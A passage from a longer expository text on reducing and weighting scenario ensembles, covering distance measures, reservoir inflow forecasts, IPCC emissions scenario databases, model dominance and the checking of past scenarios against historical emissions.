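Giving the rare future half the total weight is a larger error than leaving it out, four times as large by the Wasserstein distance and 16 times as large by the energy distance. An analyst who minimises either distance with only a few scenarios will drop a rare future early, and more readily with the energy distance.

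Ziel favours the energy distance because of how it handles scenarios' movement over time. In his toy example, three of four equally likely paths rise and one falls. All four zigzag, with peaks at even time steps except in one rising path, which peaks at odd steps. The Wasserstein method keeps that path because it is the most central of the rising ones, and gives it 75 per cent of the weight, which reverses the zigzag in the average. The energy distance selects a rising path that peaks at even steps.

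The advantage is smaller on real data. Ziel reduced the 365 daily profiles of German electricity demand in 2019 to sets of 2 to 100. With fewer than about ten profiles, the energy distance and Wasserstein methods did about equally well. With more, the energy distance method usually came closer to the full set's average and spread. He also noticed that the Wasserstein method tended to choose slightly more extreme days. He didn't test whether either method's sets led to better decisions.

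### A thousand inflow forecasts for one reservoir

For a dam operator facing a flood, the extreme scenarios may matter more than the average. Koo, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of scenario reduction approaches for reservoir inflow timeseries*, tested which distance preserves them. They trained a neural network to forecast the flow into South Korea's Daecheong reservoir and used it to generate 1,000 scenarios of the next 12 hours at each of six moments. Three moments were in a 2011 flood and three in a 2012 flood, when the inflow was rising, falling or stable. They then reduced each set to 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 scenarios.

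They used k-means for the Euclidean distance. For the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences hour by hour, they used k-median, a similar method that takes medians instead of averages. In both cases they kept the real scenario nearest each centre, because averaging can destroy the pattern over time. For example, if one run has a burst one week and another has a burst the next, their average is a low plateau that neither run contains. For the Wasserstein and energy distances, they added scenarios one at a time, always choosing the one that brought the reduced set closest to the full one.

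The energy distance best preserved the statistics of the full set. Its error in the correlations between hours was 0.69, compared with 1.07 for the Manhattan and Euclidean distances and 1.14 for the Wasserstein distance. It also had the smallest error in average inflow, but the differences there hardly matter in practice because no method's error exceeded about 0.3 per cent.

Koo and colleagues measured how well each method kept the extremes by taking the difference between the largest and smallest total inflow in a set. In one case with ten scenarios, the Euclidean and Manhattan sets spanned about 2,500 cubic metres per second, and the other two spanned less than 1,500. With 30 or more scenarios, all four methods captured the extremes adequately. But selecting 30 took about 12 minutes with the energy distance and under five seconds with the Euclidean or Manhattan distance. Koo and colleagues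 therefore recommend using either of those two to select 30 scenarios.

Koo and colleagues explain the result by probability. A rare scenario has little weight in the Wasserstein and energy distances, so dropping it changes them little, whereas clustering responds to how far away it is. This explanation fits k-means, which squares distances, so one scenario ten units from its centre counts as much as 100 scenarios one unit away. It fits k-median less well. When all 1,000 scenarios have equal weight, the Wasserstein method minimises the average distance from each scenario to the nearest one kept, and k-median minimises nearly the same quantity. The search procedures probably explain part of the gap, because clustering readjusts every group at each step, while the one-at-a-time method never reconsiders a choice. The comparison therefore ranks combinations of a distance and a search procedure,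 using only six cases. Koo and colleagues didn't test the reduced sets in flood control.

Even the full ensemble was too narrow. The actual hourly inflow fell within the range of its 1,000 scenarios only 64 per cent of the time. During the 2012 flood, inflow peaked at 3,093 cubic metres per second, slightly above the highest value in any scenario.

The finding that clustering kept the extremes also depends on having enough groups. With ten or more, k-means can put an outlier in a group of its own, as it did with future I once the analyst allowed a third group. That many groups is workable for software, which can handle 30 scenarios, but people in a planning workshop want three or four.

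### Illustrative pathways in climate assessments

The IPCC faces this limit when it presents emissions scenarios to governments. For its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, it selected four illustrative pathways from more than 400 scenarios to show the trade-off between cutting emissions early and removing carbon dioxide from the air later. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Chapter03* (2022) reports that the database for the next assessment contained 3,131 scenarios, of which 1,686 had global scope and passed checks against historical trends. IIASA, which hosts the database, notes in its *AR6 Scenario Explorer and Scenarios Database* that the new selection had to cover a wider range of climate outcomes with a limited number of pathways.

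The IPCC selected scenarios by storyline rather than by clustering. It wrote storylines about the strategies that seemed critical in the assessment, filtered the database for scenarios that matched each one, and picked the best fit. Two of the seven resulting pathways illustrate high emissions, one under current policies and one under moderate action. The other five illustrate a gradual strengthening of policy, renewables, heavy use of carbon removal, low energy demand, and a broader shift towards sustainable development.

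Starting from storylines protects unusual strategies. A low-demand pathway can be included even if only a few modelling teams have produced one, whereas a clustering method might absorb it into a larger group. But the procedure relies on the authors' judgement of which strategies are critical, and outsiders can't rerun it with different settings.

Beath, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *An exploration and evaluation framework for climate change mitigation scenarios*, offer a procedure that outsiders can rerun. They score scenarios by how difficult they would be to carry out and by how undesirable their side effects would be. They combine 22 indicators into seven dimensions:

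- environmental sustainability;
- economic feasibility;
- mineral resources;
- fairness between regions;
- the resilience of societies;
- robustness to surprises in the near term;
- the speed of social change.

Each score runs from 0 to 1, relative to the other scenarios in the set, and a higher score means greater difficulty.

They applied the framework to scenarios that keep warming below 1.5 °C in 2100, some of them after a temporary overshoot. Only 102 of the 230 such scenarios included all the required data. They grouped these by their seven scores using k-means, and used the elbow method to settle on four groups. They described each group by its centre and illustrated it with the real scenario nearest that centre.

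| Group | Main difficulties | Energy in the illustrative scenario | Carbon dioxide removal by about 2050 (billion tonnes a year) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate to high, except for near-term robustness and social change | Demand grows strongly after 2050, met mainly by renewables | 6 | REMIND |
| 2 | Environment | Demand falls until 2045; renewables, and fossil fuels with carbon capture | 10 | IMAGE |
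| 3 | Resilience, fairness, economy, environment | Demand climbs after 2040; very large growth in renewables | 9 | REMIND |
| 4 | Moderate for resilience and environment, low elsewhere | Demand falls until 2040, then rises; diverse supply | 4.5 | MESSAGE |

These are clearly different ways to reach a similar temperature, so the climate target does not determine the rest of the scenario. However, some of the differences may come from the models. When three models ran the same scenario, their scores differed noticeably. The models also contributed unequally, with REMIND supplying 49 of the 102 scenarios and a fourth model, WITCH, supplying six. The fairness and near-term robustness dimensions have a correlation of 0.77, so k-means partly counts the same difference twice.

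The scores can also show what the groups leave out. For each pair of dimensions, Beath and colleagues counted the scenarios that fall in the easiest fifth on both. No scenario did so for fairness and resilience. They can't tell whether the models are unable to produce such a future or nobody has tried, but the result gives modellers a specific gap to investigate. Clustering alone would not have found this gap, because it only groups scenarios already in the ensemble.

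### What the size of a group means

A group's centre is an average, so it can't be more extreme than the group's most extreme member on any variable. A rare future moves the centre only slightly. In the nine-future example, adding I to D–H moves the centre from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.67, 0.35), which is far from I at (1.0, 0.1). Using a real member instead of the centre doesn't help if the analyst picks that member because it is close to the centre.

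A group's size also does not indicate how likely that group is. Flickering contains 351 of 1,000 runs and Intensity only 70, but this does not mean that Flickering is five times as likely. Steinmann and colleagues warn against this inference because they spread their runs evenly over input ranges they had chosen themselves, partly to obtain interesting behaviour. The IPCC gives the same warning about the number of scenarios in each category of its database.

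Some users need typical cases. An electricity company that wants to estimate its annual fuel bill from ten representative days needs ordinary days, with weights that add up to a normal year. Ten record-breaking days would give it a very inaccurate estimate. Even in power system planning, the best representative depends on the question. Sangadiev and colleagues report that centres give more predictable results for running a power system, while medoids better capture the variability that matters for investment.

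This reply is sound when the ensemble samples something that exists independently of the modellers. If 250 of a year's 365 days are ordinary working days, a weight of 250/365 describes the year. The number of REMIND scenarios in Beath and colleagues' set, 49, reflects how much one family of models contributed and which of its scenarios reported enough data. An analyst can still use groups from such a set to show how scenarios differ, but should present the representatives without weights and separately list any extreme scenario that the grouping absorbed.

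## Scenario databases that were never designed as samples

Modelling teams send emissions scenarios to the IPCC voluntarily, and nobody decides in advance how many should come from each model or which futures they should describe. As a result, REMIND supplied 49 of the 102 scenarios in the last example. Researchers call such a collection an ensemble of opportunity, because it contains whatever scenarios teams happened to submit.

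The phrase comes from physical climate modelling. *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026), a philosophical analysis of the IPCC's methods, cites the philosopher Wendy Parker's 2010 discussion of the problem. Climate models share ideas and sometimes code, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent models would be. Physical climate modellers at least run each model once per scenario in a planned experiment, whereas the IPCC's emissions database accepts any number of scenarios from any model.

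### How a scenario gets into the database

The IPCC used to commission its own scenarios, including the 40 in the SRES report. Critics objected to the assumptions behind them, and a 2005 workshop report records the concern that the IPCC had a conflict of interest if it both created and assessed scenarios. According to Nappo, the IPCC then withdrew from scenario production in stages: it began to collect scenarios through open calls, and from its Fifth Assessment Report (2014) it also stopped supplying baselines, the no-policy cases modellers use to measure a policy's effect.

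The call for scenarios for the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) stayed open for 22 months and brought in 2,266 global scenarios, according to *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* (Kikstra, 2022). *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (Sognnaes and Peters, 2025) lists the number as 2,304. Some scenarios came from single papers, and others came from comparison projects, in which several teams run shared assumptions through their own models.

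The IPCC then vetted the scenarios, mainly by comparing their early years with historical data. The supplement to *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* lists the criteria:

| Quantity | Reference value | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| Total carbon dioxide emissions, 2019 | 44.3 billion tonnes | within 40% |
| Carbon dioxide from energy and industry, 2019 | 37.6 billion tonnes | within 20% |
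| Methane emissions, 2019 | 379 million tonnes | within 20% |
| Primary energy, 2020 | 578 exajoules | within 20% |
| Nuclear electricity, 2020 | 9.77 exajoules | within 30% |
| Solar and wind electricity, 2020 | 8.51 exajoules | within 50% |
| Change in carbon dioxide from energy and industry, 2010–2020 | none | 0 to +50% |
| Carbon dioxide captured from energy use, 2020 | none | 0 to 250 million tonnes |

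The ranges are wide enough that a scenario could pass with anything from 4.3 to 12.8 exajoules of solar and wind electricity in 2020. The criteria also stop at 2020, so a scenario that passes has a reasonable starting point but may still project a far-fetched 2050.

Of the 1,686 scenarios that passed, the IPCC assigned 1,202 to a temperature category. More than 50 models had contributed scenarios, but these 1,202 came from only 13. Four models supplied two thirds of the 1,202, and a single study supplied almost half.

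*A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026), by Beath, Smith and colleagues, describes how the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming made more exclusions case by case. The report rejected scenarios in which land use removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted as early as 2020, because that was implausible so soon after publication. It also left 30 scenarios out of the emissions statistics because their 2010 emissions were outside the range of historical estimates.

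They left out 13 more because these all came from one modelling group and had virtually identical emissions, so including them would have pulled the statistics towards that group's results. They still used the 13 in other parts of the report, where the scenarios' other features mattered. The decision was sensible, but the report had no general rule for how similar two scenarios could be before the second stopped counting as new evidence.

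### Why a share of scenarios is not a probability

The strictest AR6 category contains 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. In 50 of them, the world reaches net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2100, removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. This 52 per cent share is not the probability that a world that limits warming to 1.5 °C will reach net zero this century, because the database was not designed as a sample.

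The 52 per cent share of scenarios that reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions before 2100 depends on what researchers chose to study. A comparison project called ENGAGE supplied 25 of the 97 scenarios, and its designers set up many of them not to reach net zero before then. If ENGAGE had submitted twice as many scenarios of this kind, the share would have fallen without any change in the world's prospects.

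The database also depends on which models find solutions and which storyline modellers choose. Guivarch and colleagues point out that sometimes only the most optimistic models find a way to meet the strictest targets. The other models contribute no scenarios for those targets, so the statistics come only from the optimistic ones. Nappo reports that about 90 per cent of AR6 scenarios start from SSP2, the "middle-of-the-road" storyline. The middle half of the database therefore clusters around a population of slightly over 9 billion in 2100, although the United Nations' median projection in 2019 was nearly 11 billion.

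Sognnaes and Peters explain why reweighting, which pollsters use to correct uneven samples, doesn't work for scenarios. If a survey includes too many pensioners, pollsters reduce each pensioner's weight until the group matches its share of the population, which they know from a census. For scenarios, nobody knows what the target population is. It could be every published scenario or every plausible one, including those that nobody has modelled.

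### What one model contributes

Sognnaes and Peters measured how much the uneven contributions affected 27 findings in the IPCC's summary for policymakers. They used a jack-knife test, recalculating each median with one model left out at a time, then with one study left out at a time. If a result changes a lot when one model or study is left out, it depends heavily on that model or study.

The largest effects usually came from REMIND, which supplied 41 of the 97 scenarios in the strictest category. The table shows median reductions compared with 2019, alongside the IPCC's medians for 2 °C scenarios.

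| Reduction | All 97 scenarios | Without REMIND | 2 °C scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases by 2030 | 43% | 50% | 21% |
| Carbon dioxide by 2030 | 48% | 56% | 22% |
| Coal by 2050 | 95% | 83% | 83% |
| Gas by 2050 | 43% | 29% | 16% |

Removing REMIND's scenarios changes the coal figure by as much as switching from a 1.5 °C to a 2 °C target. The 43 per cent reduction in the first row matters politically because governments wrote it into the Sharm el-Sheikh Implementation Plan, the agreement from the 2022 UN climate conference. That number might have been higher with fewer scenarios from REMIND.

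These shifts occur because each model tends to produce certain kinds of scenarios. Given the same climate target, REMIND's scenarios use less coal and gas than those from other models but more oil, and they cut emissions more slowly at first and faster later. For 16 of the 27 findings, the IPCC's median was closer to REMIND's median than to the median of all the other models combined.

The imbalance can also distort comparisons between climate targets. REMIND is most often the dominant model in the strictest category, while MESSAGE is most often dominant in the next, where temperatures overshoot 1.5 °C by more before returning. A reader who compares the two categories to learn what overshoot involves is therefore partly comparing the two models.

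Some findings were stable under the jack-knife test. The peak year for emissions didn't move at all, because it is 2020 in almost every scenario. The median year of net-zero carbon dioxide emissions also hardly moved, because the two largest contributors happen to lie close to the median. Models that give quite different years, such as GCAM and POLES, had too few scenarios to shift it on their own. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the models agree.

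### Counting near-duplicates

Beath and colleagues propose a general replacement for case-by-case exclusions. Every scenario $i$ gets a weight

$$w_i = \frac{R_i\,Q_i}{D_i},$$

where $R_i$ is its relevance to the question and $Q_i$ its quality, both between 0 and 1. $D_i$ counts how many scenarios like it the database contains, including itself. The IPCC's vetting is a special case in which quality is either 0 or 1 and $D_i$ is always 1.

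For a single variable, the similarity count is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{k \neq i} \exp\!\left(-\frac{S_{ik}^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $S_{ik}$ is the root-mean-square difference between the paths of scenarios $i$ and $k$ over time, and $\sigma$ is the "radius of similarity", which the analyst chooses. An exact copy adds 1 to the count. A scenario at a distance of $\sigma$ adds 0.37, and one at twice that distance adds 0.02.

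Suppose an ensemble has ten scenarios of equal relevance and quality. Nine are identical, and the tenth is so far away that it adds practically nothing to their counts. Each of the nine has eight copies, so

$$D = 1 + 8 = 9, \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{9}, \qquad \text{total weight} = 9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 1.$$

The tenth scenario has $D = 1$ and a weight of 1, so it counts as much as the other nine together. If emissions reach net zero in 2090 in the nine and in 2060 in the tenth, the average year is 2087 with equal weights and 2075 with the new ones. The group also can't increase its total weight by submitting another copy, because ten weights of 1/10 still add up to 1.

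The radius strongly affects the weights. The tenth scenario gets 46 per cent of the total weight if it is $2\sigma$ from the others, but only 19 per cent if it is $\sigma$ away. Only exact copies count as similar when the radius is tiny, while all scenarios do when it is huge. Both extremes give roughly equal weights, so the analyst has to find a useful value in between.

Quality matters because the distant scenario might be an anomaly. If its quality score is 0.2 and the others score 1, its share drops from 50 to 17 per cent.

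For several variables, the analyst adds up the similarities on each variable $n$, using weights $b_n$ that sum to 1:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{n} b_n \sum_{k \neq i} \exp\!\left(-\frac{S_{ik,n}^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right).$$

Two scenarios count as half a duplicate if they match exactly on four of eight equally weighted variables and are far apart on the other four.

### Reweighting the AR6 database

Beath and colleagues tested the method on the AR6 database. They started with 15 variables that every scenario reports, covering emissions, the economy, climate policy measures and energy. To avoid double counting, they grouped variables that move together, such as coal use and carbon dioxide emissions (a correlation of 0.80), and kept one from each group. That left eight with equal weights:

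- carbon dioxide emissions;
- nitrous oxide emissions;
- consumption;
- economic output;
- carbon capture and storage;
- the carbon price;
- nuclear energy;
- renewable energy other than biomass.

As a result, two scenarios that differ only in their use of biomass or gas now count as duplicates.

Beath and colleagues based the radius on how much models' results differ when they run the same SSP storyline with the same forcing level. They tried a range of values and chose one that had a reasonably even effect across the variables. For carbon dioxide, it was 2.75 billion tonnes a year.

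Their main results use the similarity count without the quality score. In the strictest category, the median year of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions moved from 2098 to 2088, while that of net-zero carbon dioxide emissions moved by less than a year. Median carbon capture and storage in 2070 was 13 per cent higher, but many other variables hardly changed.

Only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero by 2100, and the median is the 49th to do so. The median shifted by ten years because, so near the end of the list, a modest change in the weights can move it by years. Among those 50 scenarios alone, the median moved only from 2071 to 2068. A reader who saw only the ten-year shift could easily overestimate how much the evidence as a whole had changed.

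The new weights also reduced the dominance of large contributors. Beath and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to see whether a few firms dominate a market. With $c_m$ for each contributor's share,

$$H = \sum_{m} c_m^2.$$

The index is 1 for a single contributor and $1/M$ for $M$ equal contributors. If one model produced the nine copies in the ten-scenario example and another produced the tenth scenario, the index would fall from 0.82 to 0.50, or by 39 per cent. In the two AR6 categories that return to 1.5 °C by 2100, it fell by 8 to 9 per cent for models. For projects, it fell by 11 per cent in the strictest category and 6 per cent in the other. Large contributors therefore kept most of their influence, partly because few of their scenarios are exact copies.

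The weights look sensible. In the category with more overshoot, the five lowest weights belong to MESSAGE scenarios that differ mainly in their carbon budgets, in steps of 50 billion tonnes. The ten highest in each category belong to scenarios from uncommon models or projects.

The weightings that Beath and colleagues tried did not improve balance in every respect. According to the supplement, almost all of them made the spread of scenarios across types of climate policy less even. An analyst who cares more about balance across policies than across models could therefore end up with a less balanced set by using these weights.

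Beath and colleagues also ran jack-knife tests before and after reweighting. In the strictest category, reweighting made the early end of the range of years for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions more stable, but the median less stable. The first result suggests that the early end's shift to earlier dates doesn't depend on one contributor. The weighted median was earliest when they removed ENGAGE, whose scenarios often miss net zero by design.

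### Equal weights are also a choice

The median year of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions shows how much a result can depend on the scenario weights. Every figure below uses all or some of the same 97 scenarios.

| Treatment of the scenarios | Median year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each scenario | 2098 | IPCC |
| Equal weight for each study | 2085 | Sognnaes and Peters |
| Equal weight for each model | after 2100 | Sognnaes and Peters |
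| MESSAGE removed | 2086 | Sognnaes and Peters |
| REMIND removed | after 2100 | Sognnaes and Peters |
| ENGAGE removed | 2084 | Sognnaes and Peters |
| Less weight for similar scenarios | 2088 | Beath and colleagues |

A campaigner for faster action could pick 2084, and an opponent could pick a date after 2100. Beath and colleagues acknowledge that people could choose weights to suit a preferred story, and they want analysts to report and justify every choice. They also accept that choosing the variables, radius and quality criteria takes expert judgement.

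However, declining to choose weights doesn't avoid the problem, since every scenario then counts equally. Sognnaes and Peters call equal weighting easy but "not a neutral choice", because it favours the assumptions of whoever submits the most scenarios. REMIND accounts for 42 per cent of the strictest category, and no one can give reasons for that share because it wasn't chosen.

A harder problem is that the similarity count treats repetition and independent agreement alike. It gives nine versions of a scenario from one team the same total weight as nearly identical results from nine teams working independently with different models. Eight of the single team's versions add little, whereas the agreement between the nine teams is evidence. Nappo describes how the IPCC relies on such agreement. In every AR6 scenario that limits warming to 1.5 °C, emissions peak before 2025 at the latest. This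 finding is persuasive because separate teams explored many options, including delayed action. Beath and colleagues recognise that near-identical scenarios from different models may not be redundant. An analyst could partly solve the problem by counting only duplicates from the same model or project, although models that share assumptions are not fully independent.

Rewarding scenarios for being different could also affect what modellers submit. Beath and colleagues worry that it might encourage scenarios that rely on barely realistic technologies. A team could seek more influence by submitting one unusual scenario rather than many ordinary ones.

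The most reasonable use of the weights is to test the IPCC's statistics. In the supplement's sensitivity tests, the median year of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions in the strictest category became earlier with every set of variables and every radius, but the change in gas use depended on those choices. Publishing several such results would show readers which numbers they can rely on. Sognnaes and Peters would go further and have the IPCC report full ranges and explain how the results depend on assumptions, because a median combines answers to different research questions.

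Weights can't correct for scenarios that nobody submitted. If every scenario assumes a population of about 9 billion in 2100, reweighting can't show what would happen with 11 billion. Beath and colleagues warn that their method doesn't identify such gaps, and that reweighted statistics could create a new kind of overconfidence.

### A distribution of decarbonisation speeds

Other researchers treat published scenarios much more like a sample. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios*, analyses 126 scenarios that six models produced by combining SSP storylines with forcing levels. They come from an older and smaller database than AR6's. Zhang summarises each scenario by how quickly its carbon intensity falls, meaning the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry per unit of primary energy. With $u(t)$ for the reduction since the starting year, Zhang fits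 the curve

$$u(t) = u_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-\theta t}\right)$$

to each scenario. The speed is $\theta$, and $u_{\max}$ is the largest reduction in any scenario, about 1.52. It can exceed 1 because some scenarios remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. On this curve, carbon intensity halves after about $0.40/\theta$ years, so a speed of 0.01 means 40 years.

Carbon intensity halves by 2100 in about 90 per cent of the scenarios. In about 70 per cent, it halves faster than it did in the European Union, where this took almost 60 years from 1965. Zhang then fits a lognormal distribution to the 126 speeds and uses the bootstrap to get confidence intervals for statistics such as the mean and median. The bootstrap repeatedly draws sets of scenarios from the 126, with repeats allowed.

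This is a useful description of what modellers have published, and the comparison with the European Union helps readers judge how ambitious the scenarios are. The confidence intervals are harder to interpret, because a bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary across random samples from the same population, and these scenarios are not random draws from a population of futures.

The main difficulty here is that the distribution of speeds depends on which forcing levels the modellers chose to run. If they had added another very low level, the share of fast scenarios would have risen. The six models contributed fairly evenly, with 15 to 24 scenarios each. Their Herfindahl–Hirschman index is 0.17, almost the lowest possible for six models, whereas REMIND and MESSAGE alone contribute 0.22 to the index in the strictest AR6 category. A well-balanced collection can therefore be as unsuitable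 for estimating probabilities as an unbalanced one.

Zhang says the approach adds no further prior assumptions. Guivarch and colleagues disagree in general terms, arguing that anyone who uses an ensemble's distribution as it stands implicitly assumes that all its scenarios are equally likely.

### Planning the collection

The alternative to correcting the database afterwards is to plan what goes into it, as Peters and colleagues proposed in a 2023 review of the AR6 database that Nappo discusses. Under their plan, most scenarios would come from comparison projects with research questions and protocols that reviewers had examined in advance. A new body would oversee these projects, as one does in physical climate modelling. One project could deal with fairness between regions.

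Such a body could require scenarios from several models and storylines, which would fill gaps that weights can't. Nappo cites evidence that planning helps. In *Spread in climate policy scenarios unravelled*, Dekker and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of the climate target, the model and the storyline on AR6 scenarios, but Nappo finds their results informative mainly about the target. A later study of a planned ensemble, by Al Khourdajie and colleagues, separated the effect of the storylines more clearly.

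The objection is political, because whoever decides which questions the projects study also influences which policies look possible. The IPCC stopped commissioning scenarios partly to avoid that responsibility, and Nappo warns that taking it back could lead to new accusations of bias.

Another proposal, by Pirani and colleagues (2024), would open the database to researchers while it is still growing, so that they could help check the scenarios and supply what was missing. But teams that can see one another's results might adjust their own to match, which would make agreement between them weaker evidence. Nappo doesn't choose between the proposals, but argues that the current system serves some users better than others. Diplomats negotiating a global target can learn a lot from many SSP2 scenarios, but a government planning for regional conflict or slow technological change will find few scenarios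 to work with.

Peters and colleagues would still let researchers submit individual studies, because people planning projects can't anticipate every useful question. They accept that the result would not be "a random statistical sample of all hypothetical scenarios".

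## Whether emissions and energy use stayed inside past scenario ranges

Researchers cannot derive probabilities from a set of scenarios that is not a random sample, but they can compare the set with later events. The IPCC's first scenarios date from 1990, so researchers now have more than three decades of data for this comparison. Global carbon dioxide emissions have mostly stayed inside the scenario ranges, but regional emissions and some energy sources, especially solar power, have not. Even for global emissions, researchers have reached opposite conclusions depending on which years and scenarios they compared.

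### Choices that affect the result

An analyst first has to decide which scenarios form the range. A few marker scenarios usually span a narrower range than the full collection of model runs, so an outcome can fall outside the markers but inside the collection. Many older scenarios are no-policy baselines. If emissions turn out lower than a baseline, the modellers may have misjudged the economy, or governments may have adopted policies that the baseline left out.

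She also has to choose between levels and growth rates. If a quantity goes from $X_0$ to $X_n$ in $n$ years, its compound annual growth rate is

$$g = \left(\frac{X_n}{X_0}\right)^{1/n} - 1.$$

Emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from about 6.2 billion tonnes of carbon in 1990 to 10 billion in 2018. Over 28 years, that is 1.7 per cent a year. (One tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide.)

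Comparing growth rates helps when scenarios start from different estimates for the same year. But if a scenario's starting value is wrong, its growth can look wrong even when its later level is right. Van Vuuren and O'Neill (2006) encountered this problem in *The consistency of the IPCC SRES scenarios consistent with recent literature* when they compared the SRES scenarios with data for the 1990s. The table shows emissions from energy and industry in millions of tonnes of carbon.

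| Source | 1990 | 2000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES scenarios | 5,999 | 6,896 | 15% |
| CDIAC, a US data centre | 6,126 | 6,611 | 8% |
| US Department of Energy | 6,092 | 6,703 | 10% |
| EDGAR, a European database | 6,297 | 6,972 | 11% |
| International Energy Agency (IEA) | 6,144 | 6,973 | 13% |

The SRES level for 2000 falls within the range of the inventories, but SRES growth from 1990 to 2000 is faster than in any of them because its 1990 value is lower than all of theirs. An analyst would therefore report a match when comparing levels but an overestimate when comparing growth rates.

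Statisticians also revise historical data. Asian emissions grew by 55 per cent in SRES but by 45 per cent in two of the inventories. In the early 2000s, some sources showed Chinese emissions falling in the late 1990s. Later revisions raised estimates of Chinese coal use and brought the data closer to SRES.

A strict in-or-out rule can make tiny differences look important. The world had 6.07 billion people in 2000, about 0.3 per cent below the SRES scenarios' range of 6.09 to 6.17 billion. Van Vuuren and O'Neill reasonably counted this as agreement. They gave more weight to trends than to exact values and concluded that SRES was largely consistent with the 1990s.

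For emissions, that conclusion is weak evidence about the range itself. The SRES teams had standardised their figures for 1990 and 2000, so every scenario had the same emissions in both years and the range had no width until after 2000. The comparison could still show whether the scenarios had started from good data.

### Four generations of scenarios against the data

The most complete check is *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020), which compares all four generations of IPCC scenarios with data from 1990 to 2017 or 2018. It uses marker scenarios and, for the SSPs, the baselines. For population, economic output and energy, it compares growth rates because the starting values differ between databases.

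Global emissions stayed within the IS92, SRES and SSP ranges, on a medium to high path. They rose slightly above the SA90 range after 2000. Emissions in the highest SA90 scenario grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1985 to 2020, while actual emissions grew by 1.8 per cent a year. Over 35 years, that difference adds up to about 3.5 per cent.

The highest scenario in SA90 was also its baseline, and the other three had lower emissions. No scenario in the set showed faster growth than the modellers expected, so even a small underestimate could put actual emissions above the range. The IPCC included higher-emission scenarios in the next set.

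Pedersen and colleagues sorted the scenarios into five families by storyline. The average growth rates for the whole period from 1990 to 2100 are very different:

| Family | Emissions growth a year, 1990–2100 |
|---|---|
| Global sustainability | −0.4 to 0.3% |
| Regional sustainability | 0.6 to 0.7% |
| Middle of the road | 0.8 to 1.3% |
| Regional competition | 1.2 to 1.7%, but 0.7% in SSP4 |
| Rapid growth | 1.5 to 1.8%, but −0.3 to 0.7% in two SRES scenarios that rely less on fossil fuels |

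Comparing the actual 1.7 per cent with this table would wrongly suggest that the world was following a rapid-growth scenario, because growth in many scenarios slows later in the century. The highest SA90 scenario, for example, averages 1.7 per cent up to 2020 but only 1.3 per cent over the century. When compared over the same years, actual emissions were closest to the middle-of-the-road scenarios in IS92 and to the global-sustainability scenarios in SRES and the SSPs.

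The global result also hides large regional errors. Pedersen and colleagues separated the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which are mostly rich countries, from the rest of the world.

| Actual emissions growth | IS92 | SRES | SSP baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Inside the range | Inside the range | Inside the range |
| OECD | Near the low end | Below the range | Below the range |
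| Other countries | Above the range | Above the range | Near the high end |

The global total stayed inside the SRES range even though neither group of countries did, because an overestimate for one group offset an underestimate for the other. That is acceptable for a climate modeller who needs only the total, but it would have given a diplomat negotiating how to share out emission cuts a misleading picture of where growth was coming from.

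Part of the regional gap may come from industry moving abroad. The scenarios count emissions in the country where goods are made, so emissions from making a product in China for sale in Germany count towards China. Counting emissions where the products are consumed raises emissions per person by 1.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the United States and 1.4 tonnes in the European Union. Pedersen and colleagues could not tell whether industry moving abroad was the main reason for the gap.

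Some causes of emissions also fell outside the range of the SSP baselines. World economic growth between 2005 and 2017 was slower than in any baseline, and population growth was outside the baseline range. When Pedersen and colleagues added the SSP scenarios with climate policy, population growth was well inside the wider range.

### How the choice of years changed the verdict

Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1992 to 2018, but growth was much faster from 1999 to 2012, at 2.6 per cent a year, than from 1992 to 1998 (0.6 per cent) or from 2013 to 2018 (0.8 per cent).

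Opinions about the scenarios lagged behind these periods. After emissions grew slowly in the 1990s, critics said that the IPCC's projected emissions were too high, and one claimed in 2002 that the projections were already off track. In 2007, Raupach and colleagues reported that emissions were growing faster than in most of the fossil-intensive SRES scenarios, and blamed the end of a long decline in the energy used per unit of economic output. In 2013, other researchers asked whether the top of the RCP range was too low. Growth slowed that year, and emissions moved back towards the middle of the ranges.

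Raupach and colleagues were right about the years they examined, but they made their comparison soon after the SRES scenarios began to diverge, which happened only after 2000. When a range is still narrow, a few years of unusually fast growth can push emissions past most of it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore argue for comparing scenarios with long-term trends, since the scenarios are not meant to capture short-term swings.

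An average over three decades can hide a lasting change in the last few years. Pedersen and colleagues note that the slowdown from 2013 to 2016 was unusual because no major financial crisis caused it. They suggest that climate policy, cheaper renewables and the expansion of fracking may have contributed. The full record is still the fairest test of an old scenario set, but if these causes persist, the most recent years are more useful to planners judging which scenarios remain plausible.

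### The dispute over RCP8.5

The dispute over which scenarios remain plausible came to focus on RCP8.5, the highest of the four RCPs. In that scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) places it at around the 90th percentile of the baselines available when researchers selected it. Many climate researchers nevertheless treated it as "business as usual", the most likely future without further climate policy.

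Hausfather and Peters argued against using RCP8.5 as a baseline in *Nature* in 2020. Fossil emissions were already below the RCP8.5 path, and in the IEA's scenario for current policies the gap widened by 2040. They recommended RCP4.5 or RCP6.0 as more realistic baselines, with about 3 °C of warming by 2100.

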